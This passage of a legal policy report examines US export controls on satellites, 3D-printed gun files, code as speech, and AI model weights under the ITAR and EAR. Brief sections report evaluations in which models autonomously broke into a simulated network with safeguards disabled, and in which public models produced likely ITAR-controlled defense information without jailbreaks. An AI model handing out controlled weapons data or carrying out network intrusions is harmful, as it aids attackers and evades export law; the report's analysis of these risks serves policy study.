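Satellites moved in the opposite direction, from Commerce back to State. The United States had transferred some commercial communications satellites from State to Commerce in 1992 and the rest in 1996. Their makers wanted cheap launches, which China offered on its Long March rockets.

In February 1996 a Long March rocket crashed shortly after liftoff and destroyed Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. Engineers from Loral and other Western companies reviewed the Chinese investigation of the crash, and Loral passed findings to China without a license. Space rockets and ballistic missiles share much of their technology, so a House committee under Christopher Cox investigated whether American companies had helped China improve its missiles. Loral settled the government's charges for $20 million in 2002. Boeing and Hughes settled charges over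 earlier launch failures for $32 million in 2003.

Congress acted before those settlements. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 1999 put all satellites and related items on the munitions list from March 15, 1999, and took away the President's power to remove them. It did not require a finding that a television satellite had a military character or met any other test in the State Department's regulations. Congress reclassified satellites even though the trouble had come from technical advice about a rocket, and such advice about launch vehicles already counted as a defense service.

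American companies then lost market share, though estimates of the loss differ widely. The Satellite Industry Association, a trade group, put the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue at about 63% in the late 1990s and a little over 40% in the years after the law. Supporters of reform in Congress cited a steeper fall, from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. That comparison starts four years before the law took effect, so the law cannot explain the whole decline.

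The cost in sales is just as uncertain. In a 2007 survey by the Air Force and the Commerce Department, space companies attributed about $588 million a year in lost foreign sales to the ITAR between 2003 and 2006. The Aerospace Industries Association, another trade group, estimated in 2012 that satellite makers had lost $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's figure, even though the survey covered the wider space industry.

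An estimate based on market share depends on an assumption about what American companies would have sold without the law. Demand for satellites fell sharply after the telecommunications boom ended around 2000, and European manufacturers had merged into stronger competitors. But the rules plainly lost American companies some sales. The Franco-Italian manufacturer Thales Alenia Space advertised an "ITAR-free" satellite, and Chinese rockets launched several of them. Customers would have had little reason to ask for such a product if American parts had not brought export restrictions with them. The survey's figure is the better guide to direct losses, though companies may not have known about customers who never approached them.

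In April 2012 the Defense and State Departments reported to Congress that lower-performance remote-sensing satellites and most communications satellites could safely move to Commerce. In January 2013 Congress returned the power to move them. The departments published their rules in May 2014, and the main transfer took effect on November 10, after the satellites had spent more than 15 years on the munitions list.

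Satellites with specified capabilities, such as very sharp imaging, stayed on the munitions list. Commerce created new entries for the others, including 9A515 for spacecraft. Congress also kept a ban, which the President can waive, on exports to China and launches from there. Under Commerce's rules, a foreign-made satellite going to China falls under American control if it contains any 9A515 content. The transfer therefore helped American companies sell to Europe and Japan but did not reopen the trade that had caused the scandal.

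### Printable gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told the company to take down ten sets of files and request commodity jurisdiction rulings on them. The company filed the requests that June. In June 2015, a month after the company sued, the department ruled that the Liberator files and some others were technical data under the ITAR.

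The company asked for an order allowing it to publish while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit refused in 2016, holding that the public interest in national security outweighed the company's interest for the time being. The Popular Science headline *3D-Printed Gun Files Aren’t Free Speech, Court Rules* overstated the result, because the judges had not decided whether the files were protected speech.

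The State Department reversed itself after a change of administration. In May 2018 it proposed moving most ordinary firearms to Commerce, and in a June settlement it agreed to allow publication and pay about $40,000 of the company's legal costs. A group of states sued, and on July 31, the day before the company planned to release its files, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the permission to publish. In November 2019 he set the permission aside because the department had not notified Congress or explained its change of position.

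The firearms transfer took effect on March 9, 2020. Most non-automatic firearms up to .50 caliber moved to Commerce, while automatic weapons stayed with State. Under Commerce's usual rules, anyone could have removed the gun files from control by posting them online. Commerce therefore wrote an exception that keeps a posted file under control if it is for producing a firearm, frame or receiver and is "ready for insertion" into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool.

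The states sued again, and another Seattle judge kept the files under the State Department's control. In April 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order, holding that the bar on courts reviewing decisions to add items to the munitions list also covers decisions to remove them. The ruling settled which department governed the files, eight years after the Liberator's release.

Commerce's exception leaves a gap like the one between Karn's book and his disk. A design file that a printer cannot read directly may fall outside the rule, yet free software can convert many such files into printer instructions in minutes, which is far easier than typing in code from a book. The rule still stops a website from offering the printer-ready file worldwide, and that may be the most an export control can do once designs are circulating.

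### Code as speech after the New Jersey case

State law became a second obstacle for Defense Distributed. In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general told the company to stop publishing its files for residents of the state, and in November the legislature made it a crime to distribute code for printing guns to people there who were not licensed or registered manufacturers. For part of that autumn the company mailed the files on USB drives and memory cards. It resumed online distribution in 2020, but now screens out unlicensed people in New Jersey and everyone outside the United States.

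The company challenged the New Jersey law, and the case reached the Third Circuit after "years of procedural maneuvering across multiple courts" (*Is Code Protected Speech?*, Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026). The case concerned a state criminal law rather than an export control, but the court had to decide when the First Amendment covers code. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held in February that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas.

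Courts are to consider the kind of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom and why, and what the code conveys. Krause rejected the comparison with a musical score, reasoning that a score has no purely functional use. She added that a law against distributing computer viruses is not unconstitutional just because a virus also shows other programmers how to write one.

Krause did not decide whether the gun files were expressive. The complaint listed many file formats without explaining what the files did or which ones the law prohibited, and the company had declined a chance to add details. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026), the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protection for their code, depending on how expressive judges find it. One of the losing parties complained in the Second Amendment Foundation's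 *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the court had relied largely on "legal technicalities".

The Third Circuit refused a rehearing in April. In August the company's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to take the case. Their *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) opens with a dispute over whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). By early December the Court had not said whether it would hear the case.

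No appeals court ruling now in force bars the government from requiring an export license for code. Under *Junger*, the First Amendment still protects source code in the Sixth Circuit, while the Third Circuit asks for evidence of expressive use. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a copyright case about software for unlocking DVDs, the Second Circuit presumed that the First Amendment covers not only source code but also object code when programmers exchange it. The court still upheld the law at issue because it targeted what the software did.

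Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They partly rely on reading *Bernstein* as a ruling that object code is not speech, although Fletcher left that question open. Their conclusion about weights is plausible under the Third Circuit's test, since people mostly share weights to run a model. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study would have a better claim to protection.

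### What moved the line

Civilian use, foreign supply and politics were all present in these cases. They can be tested against the dates:

| Move | Civilian use beforehand | Foreign supply beforehand | What preceded the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption to Commerce, 1996 | Wide and growing | Code already available abroad | Industry pressure, lawsuits and a presidential decision |
| Satellites to State, 1999 | Almost entirely commercial | European competitors | A launch failure and a scandal over China |
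| Satellites to Commerce, 2014 | Still commercial | Stronger, with "ITAR-free" models | Lost sales, a favorable security review and a new law |
| Gun files to Commerce, 2020–2021 | Firearms sold in ordinary shops for generations | Foreign gunmakers, and files already copied abroad | A change of administration and a settlement |

Wide civilian use existed before every move, so it cannot explain the timing. Despite such use, Congress put commercial satellites on the munitions list, and the State Department refused to take Karn's disk off it in 1995. Civilian use does help explain which items people tried to get off the list, since few companies lobby for a product that has no civilian buyers.

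Foreign supply is a stronger explanation for the satellite change than for the executive order on encryption. American satellite companies could point to particular competitors and lost sales, and Congress acted after the Defense Department had agreed that most of the satellites posed little risk. The encryption order expressly allowed Commerce to keep controls on products that foreign companies already sold. Foreign supply better explains the 2000 encryption rule, because by then key recovery had found few buyers and foreign companies were selling strong encryption without it.

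Politics best explains when the moves happened. The Obama administration drafted a transfer of firearms as part of its wider reform of the lists but set it aside after the Sandy Hook school shooting in December 2012. The next administration completed the transfer, though the guns had not changed and the case for moving them was much the same.

But officials drew the new lines mainly by the items' design or performance, not by politics. State kept military encryption, satellites with listed capabilities and automatic weapons. Officials could divide these classes because each contained a military version they could describe separately. Gun files were harder to divide this way because a hobbyist and a smuggler can use the same file, so Commerce drew its line by how close the file was to a working weapon.

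Karn, Bernstein and Defense Distributed had all begun with commodity jurisdiction requests, but none of the requests released the disk, the Snuffle code or the Liberator files from munitions controls. Applicants could use the procedure to find out which list applied, but people who thought the list was wrong had to persuade a President, Congress or a new administration to change it.

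## Applying the munitions tests to AI models

The term "artificial intelligence" did not appear on the US Munitions List in 2023, according to Export Compliance Manager's *Regulating AI* (2023). The list did cover some equipment that relies on AI, such as flight controls that let drones fly in swarms. Anyone classifying a model therefore has to work mostly from entries written for weapons and electronics.

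In each of the five invented cases below, an American company wants to send a model's weights to a customer in Norway. The question is whether the model is a defense article, in which case the company needs the State Department's approval.

### An office assistant for an army

A company trains a general-purpose model and sells it to businesses, schools and governments. The Norwegian army buys a copy to draft memos, translate documents and plan staff leave.

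No munitions entry describes a model like this, but a catch-all for software used with a listed military network could cover it if the army runs it on that network. The company can still use the general-purpose release if design papers and marketing plans from the model's development show that it had no particular product in mind. The release is available even if the company knew armies would buy the model, because it depends on the equipment the developer had in mind, not the customers. If the papers mention both office computers and military command systems, the company can rely on the shared-development release instead. The model is therefore probably not a defense article, and the company turns to the Commerce list.

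Lawyers could disagree about Category XXI, the holding category for items that have no entry yet. Under the policy section in the eCFR, the releases apply only where "specially designed" is the basis for control, and Category XXI does not use that phrase. If a model gave armies a critical advantage, the State Department could add it to the category even though this army uses it for paperwork. The company would reply that writing better memos does not give an army a critical advantage. That is a good argument for an ordinary model, but it weakens as the model gets better at other tasks.

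### The same model, fine-tuned for operational planning

The US Defense Department pays the company to fine-tune the model on military doctrine, exercise records and old operation plans. The new version proposes how to move units and which targets to strike first. When an officer approves a plan, the model sends the orders to artillery and missile batteries. Norway wants the same version.

According to the eCFR, Category XI covers command and communications systems specially designed to "integrate, incorporate, network, or employ" certain listed weapons. Those weapons must be listed in entries that do not use the term "specially designed", as howitzers and anti-tank missiles are. The contract and the choice of training data point only to military use, so no release from the "specially designed" definition is available. The company probably needs the State Department's approval.

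The answer is less clear if the model only writes plans and has no connection to weapons. Another paragraph of Category XI covers "developmental electronic equipment or systems" that the Defense Department funds under contracts dated July 1, 2015 or later. It excludes equipment that is in production, equipment that a commodity jurisdiction ruling has placed under the EAR, and equipment that the contract identifies as being for both civil and military applications, so one sentence in the contract could decide the case. Export Compliance Manager wrote in 2023 that the results of any AI research the Defense Department funds for military purposes would fall under the munitions list. These exclusions make the present text narrower than that.

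The company could also argue that the model has been on sale for a year and is therefore in production. The government would answer that the fine-tuned version is a new product, and it would probably win, since the fine-tuning changed what the model does. The company would have a stronger argument that a file of weights is not "electronic equipment or systems", because the intelligence paragraph in the same category lists software separately from systems and equipment.

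Even if the model weights were ruled to be outside the munitions list, the company might need approval to help the Norwegian army use them. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* warns that helping foreigners design, improve or integrate a targeting system may be a defense service even when no file is transferred.

### A target-recognition network for a missile

A manufacturer trains a small neural network to recognize armored vehicles in infrared images. The network runs on a processor inside an anti-tank missile and picks the target.

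The network in an anti-tank missile's seeker is the easiest case. Category IV lists anti-tank missiles and the seeker and guidance systems specially designed for them. The network gained its ability to find a tank during development, the seeker needs that ability to work, and the missile appears in every development record. Friling Law considers AI that identifies targets or guides weapons unlikely to count as commercially separable from the weapon.

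The ingredients of the network need not have the same status. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, suggests looking for signs of purpose at each stage of a model's development. Basic machine-learning algorithms have so many uses that most would remain uncontrolled even if the finished model were controlled. Training data is better evidence of purpose, because people select and label it with a goal in mind. Many arms producers label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the purpose easier to establish. A collection of infrared tank images that the manufacturer labeled by aim point could be technical data, but the free image-recognition network the manufacturer started from would not be.

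Lawyers could disagree if the manufacturer had developed one network for both the missile and a civilian drone that looks for stranded vehicles after floods. With the right documents, the shared-development release would apply. But the ITAR also treats software "directly related to defense articles" as technical data, and that definition, reproduced on CustomsMobile, does not use the words "specially designed". The government could argue that the release therefore does not affect it. If the two products use identical weights, the manufacturer has the better argument, because under the government's reading it would gain nothing from a release that expressly covers software. In practice, the manufacturer would probably train the missile version further, and that version would need its own release.

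### A model that analyzes intercepted signals

A company builds a model for an intelligence agency. The model takes recordings of radio traffic, identifies the transmitters, transcribes speech and flags messages of interest.

Two paragraphs of Category XI could apply. One covers electronic warfare systems that intercept and identify signals for immediate threat detection or targeting, so it would apply if soldiers used the model in the field. The other is the intelligence paragraph, whose temporary text includes analytic software. A model that the company built for an intelligence agency is a defense article under either paragraph.

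In a harder version of the case, the agency uses one model to turn recordings into text, then gives the transcripts to a commercial language model with written instructions on what to look for. The language model's developer would say that its model reads text and does not "analyze and produce information from" the electromagnetic spectrum. The government would point out that the paragraph applies "regardless of transmission medium" and argue that a transcript is the same signal in another form.

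Even if the government won that argument, the commercial model would fall outside the paragraph, which covers only software specially designed for intelligence purposes. The ITAR could cover the transcription model, the connecting code and the assembled system but not the commercial model, which does most of the reading.

### A general-purpose model fine-tuned on controlled data

A defense contractor fine-tunes a commercial model on its drawings, test reports and repair manuals for a listed radar, so that its engineers can ask the model questions instead of searching through files. The contractor wants to share the model with a Norwegian partner.

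The files remain technical data, but it is less clear whether the weights are too. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines the term as information needed to design, make, operate or repair a defense article, as well as directly related software. If the model can state the radar's tolerances or guide a mechanic through a repair, the weights probably qualify as either information or software. Friling Law takes a similar view, reasoning that classification depends on the information in a file, not the file's type.

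If the contractor tests the model and cannot extract any controlled detail, the government could still rely on the rule that a defense article remains one when built into another product. That rule fits the QRS-11 sensor well because a mechanic can find the sensor in an airliner and remove it, but nobody can point to the part of a weights file that holds a drawing. The contractor might compare the model to an engineer who has read the drawings, and who exports technical data by sharing their contents but not by traveling abroad.

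The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but the contractor can give the partner a copy of the model, which the partner can then query for years. Failing to extract controlled data in tests also proves little, because someone may later find a better prompt. The safer course is to treat the weights as controlled. The ITAR has no minimum share of controlled content, so even one controlled drawing among a million ordinary documents raises the same question, and the contractor cannot simply remove that drawing from the finished model.

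Small changes in the facts would produce different results:

| Case | Changed fact | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | The army connects the model to a command system for missiles | The ITAR covers the command system, but the model on its own keeps its release |
| Planning model | The contract names civil emergency planning as a second purpose, and the model has no link to weapons | EAR |
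| Missile network | The manufacturer sells only the unmodified network it started from | EAR, or no control if the network is already published |
| Signals model | A phone company commissioned the model to find sources of interference, and an intelligence agency bought it later | EAR |
| Model trained on radar files | The contractor leaves the weights alone and lets the model search a separate database of the files | The weights stay outside the ITAR, but the database is technical data, and so are answers that repeat its contents |

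### Purpose against capability

The formula for "specially designed" shows how a very capable model can stay off the munitions list. A model is software, so P is true and the formula becomes:

S = (C₁ ∨ C₂) ∧ ¬(R₁ ∨ R₂ ∨ R₃ ∨ R₄ ∨ R₅)

A model's abilities affect only the first catch in the "specially designed" test. If the developer's records establish that the general-purpose release applies, the model is not specially designed, even if it meets that catch. A model that can break into computer networks qualifies for the release on the same terms as one that can only write memos.

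The "critical military or intelligence advantage" standard works the other way, because officials weigh the item's capability and not the developer's purpose.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the two tests can differ. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that the institute had modeled the likely threats to the network, reviewed its security design and not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into the network without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and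 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A separate evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but it did not succeed against fully hardened ones. Its evasion score was 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The evasion result matters for the military question because an army attacking a defended network usually wants to stay hidden.

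OpenAI would probably obtain a release for Astra under the "specially designed" test. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute regards attack skills as increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming, rather than something developers train for explicitly. OpenAI knows about these skills because it tests its models for them, but it would lose the general-purpose release only if it developed the model for a particular weapon or type of equipment.

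A government lawyer looking for an existing entry that depends on capability alone might turn to an entry in Category XI, but it fits a general-purpose model poorly. It covers systems that "hinder the reception, operation, or effectiveness of adversary electronics", without the words "specially designed". Read literally, that includes breaking into a network and shutting it down. But the phrase comes from a paragraph on electronic combat, which gives jamming equipment as an example and does not mention software.

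Category XXI is the more plausible route. A model that could cheaply and repeatedly compromise a well-protected network would be useful to any military or intelligence service. One argument against control is that this advantage may not last. The AI Security Institute found that in 2025 open-weight models lagged 6 to 10 months behind the best models on cyber tasks, and that the gap later narrowed. It cautioned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in performance. A lead of a few months can still matter in cyber operations, so the prospect of similar open models weakens the case for control but does not defeat it.

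The stronger objection to a listing is that every foreign customer would need State Department approval to receive the weights, and a company would need the same approval before explaining the model's controlled technical details to a French colleague. SIPRI concludes that export controls cannot cover all transfers of widely applicable models without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. The standard allows officials to list a model like Astra, but these consequences make a listing unattractive. When the US government first used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, in June 2026, it acted under the Commerce Department's rules instead (HSF Kramer, 2026).

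The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to such conflicts by naming the item on a list. For a model, that means describing the dangerous ability. OpenAI already has such a description for its own use. One way for a model to reach its "Critical" cyber threshold is to be able to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at the level below. A company can use some judgment in applying that definition, but exporters facing criminal penalties would want to know how many systems count as "many" and who decides which ones are hardened.

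### The Law Reform Institute's tests

A model can also produce controlled information without being a defense article itself. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes a test of whether this already happens. The Law Reform Institute, led by former State Department lawyers, tested publicly available models from four leading US developers on several categories of defense articles. An ITAR expert who had previously analyzed commodity jurisdiction requests for the Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) helped assess the answers. Every model produced information that was probably ITAR-controlled in at least one category.

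The testers asked straightforward questions and did not use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The results may therefore understate what a determined user could obtain. Developers have since strengthened some defenses. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of the forbidden requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But those tests cover hacking, and a question about radar design may not trigger the same safeguards.

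The institute presented its tests as a proof of concept, not a benchmark. It did not publish the categories, to avoid helping people get around the ITAR, so others cannot easily repeat the work. Nobody built the items to check the answers. Accuracy arguably matters to the legal question too, since wrong instructions are not information needed to make a weapon. An expert's opinion that something is "likely" technical data is also not a State Department ruling.

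Even with these limits, the tests show a problem with classifying weights by what a model can produce. If a model became technical data whenever it could produce technical data, ordinary commercial models from all four developers would be defense articles, a result few people would accept. The best reason to treat the contractor's radar model as technical data is that the contractor put controlled files into it. On that view, two models could give the same answer about a radar and be classified differently, although both answers would have the same status.

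### Published information and individual answers

Just Security gives several reasons why the exclusions for public information may not cover a model's output, even though much of what models learn comes from public web pages. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that no one has published. Some web pages meet the EAR's test for published information but not the ITAR's narrower one. An answer that one user receives privately does not become public just because anyone could use the model.

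The point about new combinations is the most important of these, but it can be hard to apply, because a good engineer could derive many useful answers from the general principles that the ITAR leaves uncontrolled. At some point a derived answer becomes specific enough to count as information for making a particular weapon. A reviewer would need to compare the answer with both the technical literature and the munitions list to decide whether it was that specific.

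### Who exports an answer

If a user in China gets controlled information from an American model, someone has to be responsible for the export. The EAR defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to determine and control the sending of the item, while the ITAR does not define the term. Just Security argues that the user is the recipient and cannot also be the exporter. It considers the developer the most defensible choice when the developer hosts the model, because the developer decides who gets access and which safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so proving that a user tricked the model would not automatically protect the developer.

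*How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) also treats the developer or deployer as potentially responsible. The paper is not independent support, because Khawam and Schnabel both work at the Law Reform Institute.

Just Security's view is the better reading of the EAR definition because the developer has more control than anyone else over whether answers containing controlled information go out, though the point is more open under the ITAR. The developer still has a serious counterargument. Unlike an engineer who emails a drawing abroad, it chooses neither the information nor the recipient when a stranger asks a question, and it usually does not see the answer before the user does. The usual position on cloud software, that access is not an export if no executable code changes hands, helps the developer somewhat, but it covers only access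 to the model and does not excuse sending controlled information.

The responsible person is easier to identify when an American engineer gets an answer and forwards it to a foreign colleague, because the engineer has made the export. Open weights raise a different problem because someone in China can run the model on their own computer. The answer is then produced in China, so any export must have happened when the weights left the United States.

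A responsible developer would still struggle to comply. An expert can take hours to decide whether one piece of information is controlled, and the answer may depend on the user's nationality and location, which users can misstate. Blocking every subject on either list would rule out large parts of aerospace, manufacturing and computing. Just Security therefore proposes stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for ordinary dual-use items, taking some account of what foreign models can already provide. This is more realistic than demanding perfect filtering, but DDTC and BIS would have to decide which subjects matter most, and neither had issued authoritative guidance when the article appeared.

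A developer's own foreign employees may cause a deemed export if they get controlled information from an unreleased model. Just Security recommends the technology control plans that universities and defense companies already use, which include logs, access limits, training and audits.

### Why models are harder to sort than hardware

An inspector could tell the hypothetical F-35 fuel pump from the civil version by its housing and materials. A fine-tuned model can have the same form and fit as the original, because its file can be the same size and run on the same chips. Comparing the files would show only that the numbers in them differ, so officials would have to rely on the developer's records and on tests of the model's behavior. A customer could later change that behavior for a small fraction of the original training cost.

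One set of weights can also support several products. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model, according to Timewell, a Japanese provider of export-compliance services. Fable 5 came with strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. OpenAI's Astra refuses more cyber requests from users OpenAI considers higher-risk. If a company exports the weights, officials should probably judge what the model can do without safeguards, because the recipient may be able to remove them. Customers of a hosted service get the model with its safeguards.

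A manufacturer can measure a howitzer's range before shipping the first one, but a model's abilities are harder to establish in advance because they can depend on how many tokens, the small units of text that models process, it is allowed to use. When the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, performance kept improving up to the test's limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expected further gains with a larger budget. A developer could therefore correctly report that its model failed a test, while a customer who pays for more tokens gets a different result.

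More testing before release would help, but export controls can apply to the tests themselves. A British specialist working for an American laboratory might check whether a model can explain how to weaponize anthrax. Showing the specialist the answer could require State Department approval, because the ITAR exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. Bloomfield and colleagues note that authorization can take a month or more, but laboratories often have weeks to finish an evaluation. In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for general authorizations to cover such tests.

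One reply to these objections is that export controls already handle software, as Tech Policy Press points out, and modified goods, which exporters classify separately from the originals. Just Security, though critical, credits the agencies with adapting to encryption and 3D printing.

The reply is largely right about the planning model, the missile network and the signals model. In each case a developer made a version for a military or intelligence customer, and the contracts and training data record that purpose. SIPRI recommends official guidance on when a model counts as "specially designed or modified", and such guidance would resolve many of the remaining doubts without a new list.

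It is less convincing for hosted models. As Tech Policy Press also observes, regulators built these powers around separate transfers of an identifiable item, whereas a hosted model is always available to its users.

The reply also fails when the modification happens abroad. Suppose a Norwegian company buys the weights of a commercial model that can already interpret images, then fine-tunes them for its own missile without American help or controlled data. The original left the United States as a civilian product, and no American has exported a defense article or provided a defense service, so the munitions list would not cover the result. Legally, the purchase is much like buying American bolts for the missile, even though the weights help the missile recognize a tank.

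## Model weights as an entry on the dual-use list

A model that the munitions list does not describe may still need a license under the Commerce list. BIS added an entry to that list for a narrow kind of AI software in January 2020, and another for the weights of the largest closed models in January 2025. The first entry appears to have lapsed in 2023, and BIS repealed the second in November 2026.

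### The 2020 entry for satellite-image software

BIS put the 2020 entry in the 0Y521 series, the EAR's temporary category for items without a permanent entry. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) sets out the rules for the series. Commerce can add an item, with the agreement of Defense and State, if it may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage or if foreign policy reasons justify control. The classification lasts one year, and BIS can extend it provided the government proposes an international control on the item. If BIS neither extends the classification nor gives the item a permanent entry, the item becomes EAR99.

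The new entry, 0D521, covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a type of network often used on images, to analyze geospatial pictures and point clouds. The software had to do all of the following:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, and collecting examples of what the object does and does not look like.
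2. Adjust the positive examples for scale, color and rotation.
3. Train the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in images by matching its rotational pattern.

These conditions made the entry easy to apply but easy to avoid. A program without a graphical interface fell outside it. So did a general machine-learning library, because it was not specially designed for satellite images. The entry covered only the training tool, not the network it produced. But for software that met every condition, exporters needed a license for every country except Canada, and the only license exception was for US government agencies.

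BIS was also studying longer-term controls on AI under the 2018 export control statute, but this entry was not one of them, as the law firm Akin Gump stressed in *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020). The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the pandemic prevented the Arrangement's 2020 plenary, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Extends Temporary Export Controls on Geospatial Artificial Intelligence Software* (2021). BIS extended the entry in January 2021 and again in January 2022. To extend it beyond three years, BIS would have needed the Under Secretary for Industry and Security to determine that the extension served national security or foreign policy (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

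There is no sign of such a determination. In June 2026, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, still contained the entry but gave January 6, 2023 as the date the software would become EAR99. The last amendment was in January 2022. The control therefore seems to have expired after three years without becoming permanent.

### What ECCN 4E091 covered

For model weights, BIS took almost the opposite approach and wrote an entry that did not depend on a model's purpose. ECCN 4E091 was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which also restricted exports of advanced chips to most of the world. The entry covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters meant every value a model learns during training, including its weights.

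The operations were the additions, multiplications and other calculations performed in training. Developers had to count those used in pretraining (the long first stage on a large body of data) and in all later training, such as fine-tuning. They did not have to count those used to collect and curate the data.

BIS showed how to do the count for a simple network with N parameters. Processing one piece of data takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backward through the network to correct the parameters takes twice as many, or 4N. For D pieces of data, which in a language model are tokens, the total is:

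T = 6ND

The entry had two main exclusions. It did not cover published weights, so open-weight models were free of it. It also did not cover closed models weaker than the best open one. To apply the second exclusion, officials would identify the most capable published model, using a combination of common benchmarks. They would then work out F, the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to train a model equally capable. A closed model trained with fewer than F operations was exempt. The entry therefore covered a closed model if:

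T ≥ max(10²⁶, F)

BIS specified that F should not fall when training methods improved, so that developers could count on exempt models staying exempt. In January 2025 BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so the fixed threshold applied.

If a company trained a published model further, its version stayed exempt unless the additional training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of F, whichever was higher. The rule's preamble gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, but the entry was the binding text. A company that added 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have stayed exempt despite exceeding the preamble's figure.

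### One model through the entry

Suppose an American company trains a closed model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, then trains it further on reasoning and coding. About 12% of the training operations use unpublished text that the company's older closed model generated.

That text matters because of a rule for counting training operations. If more than 10% of the training operations used unpublished data generated by a single model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data. If the generating model was closed, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it.

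| Step | Operations added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining: 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹³) | 9.0 × 10²⁵ | 9.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Further training | 0.5 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Writing the text with the older model | 0.1 × 10²⁵ | 9.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Training the older model | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 13.6 × 10²⁵ |

The total is 1.36 × 10²⁶, so the entry covers the model. If the older model's text had accounted for 9% of the operations instead of 12%, the last two rows would not count. The total would be 9.5 × 10²⁵ and the entry would not apply, although the two versions might perform almost identically.

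The answer could also change after training. If another developer published a model good enough to raise F to 1.5 × 10²⁶, the company's model would become exempt without any change to its weights.

A second company starts from a published model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and keeps its version closed. If it adds 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the total passes 10²⁶, but the version is exempt as a modest derivative. If it adds 3 × 10²⁵, the entry covers the version.

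### Who could receive the weights

Exporting weights controlled under 4E091 required a license for every destination. BIS then listed 18 partners, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and Norway, whose companies could use a new license exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. The list included only ten of the EU's 27 members. BIS would by default deny licenses for recipients headquartered anywhere else outside the United States.

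For the company in the example, the results would have been:

| Recipient | Result |
|---|---|
| A Norwegian company that stores the weights in Norway | No license, if the facility meets set security standards |
| A French company that stores them in Brazil | The same, since France is a partner and Brazil is not under a US arms embargo |
| A Polish company in Warsaw | License required, with a presumption of denial |
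| A Brazilian engineer on the developer's permanent staff in California | No license, under an exemption from the deemed export rule |
| A Polish company that sends questions to the hosted model | No new restriction |

BIS deliberately left hosted access uncontrolled so that foreign customers could keep using the most advanced models while the weights stayed in secure places. It controlled the weights rather than the architecture or code because a rival could often look up or reverse-engineer those, but could not train equivalent weights without thousands of advanced chips. Someone with the weights could also remove a model's safeguards more easily. Because the file is easy to copy, a single diversion could put a model permanently in the hands of a terrorist group.

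### Models trained abroad

The entry also covered models that no American had worked on. Under a "foreign direct product" rule, American law can cover a foreign-made item because of the American technology used to make it. BIS wrote a new rule of this kind for weights, treating the advanced chips in a data center as major components of a plant and the weights as the plant's product. The weights were subject to the EAR if the chips were.

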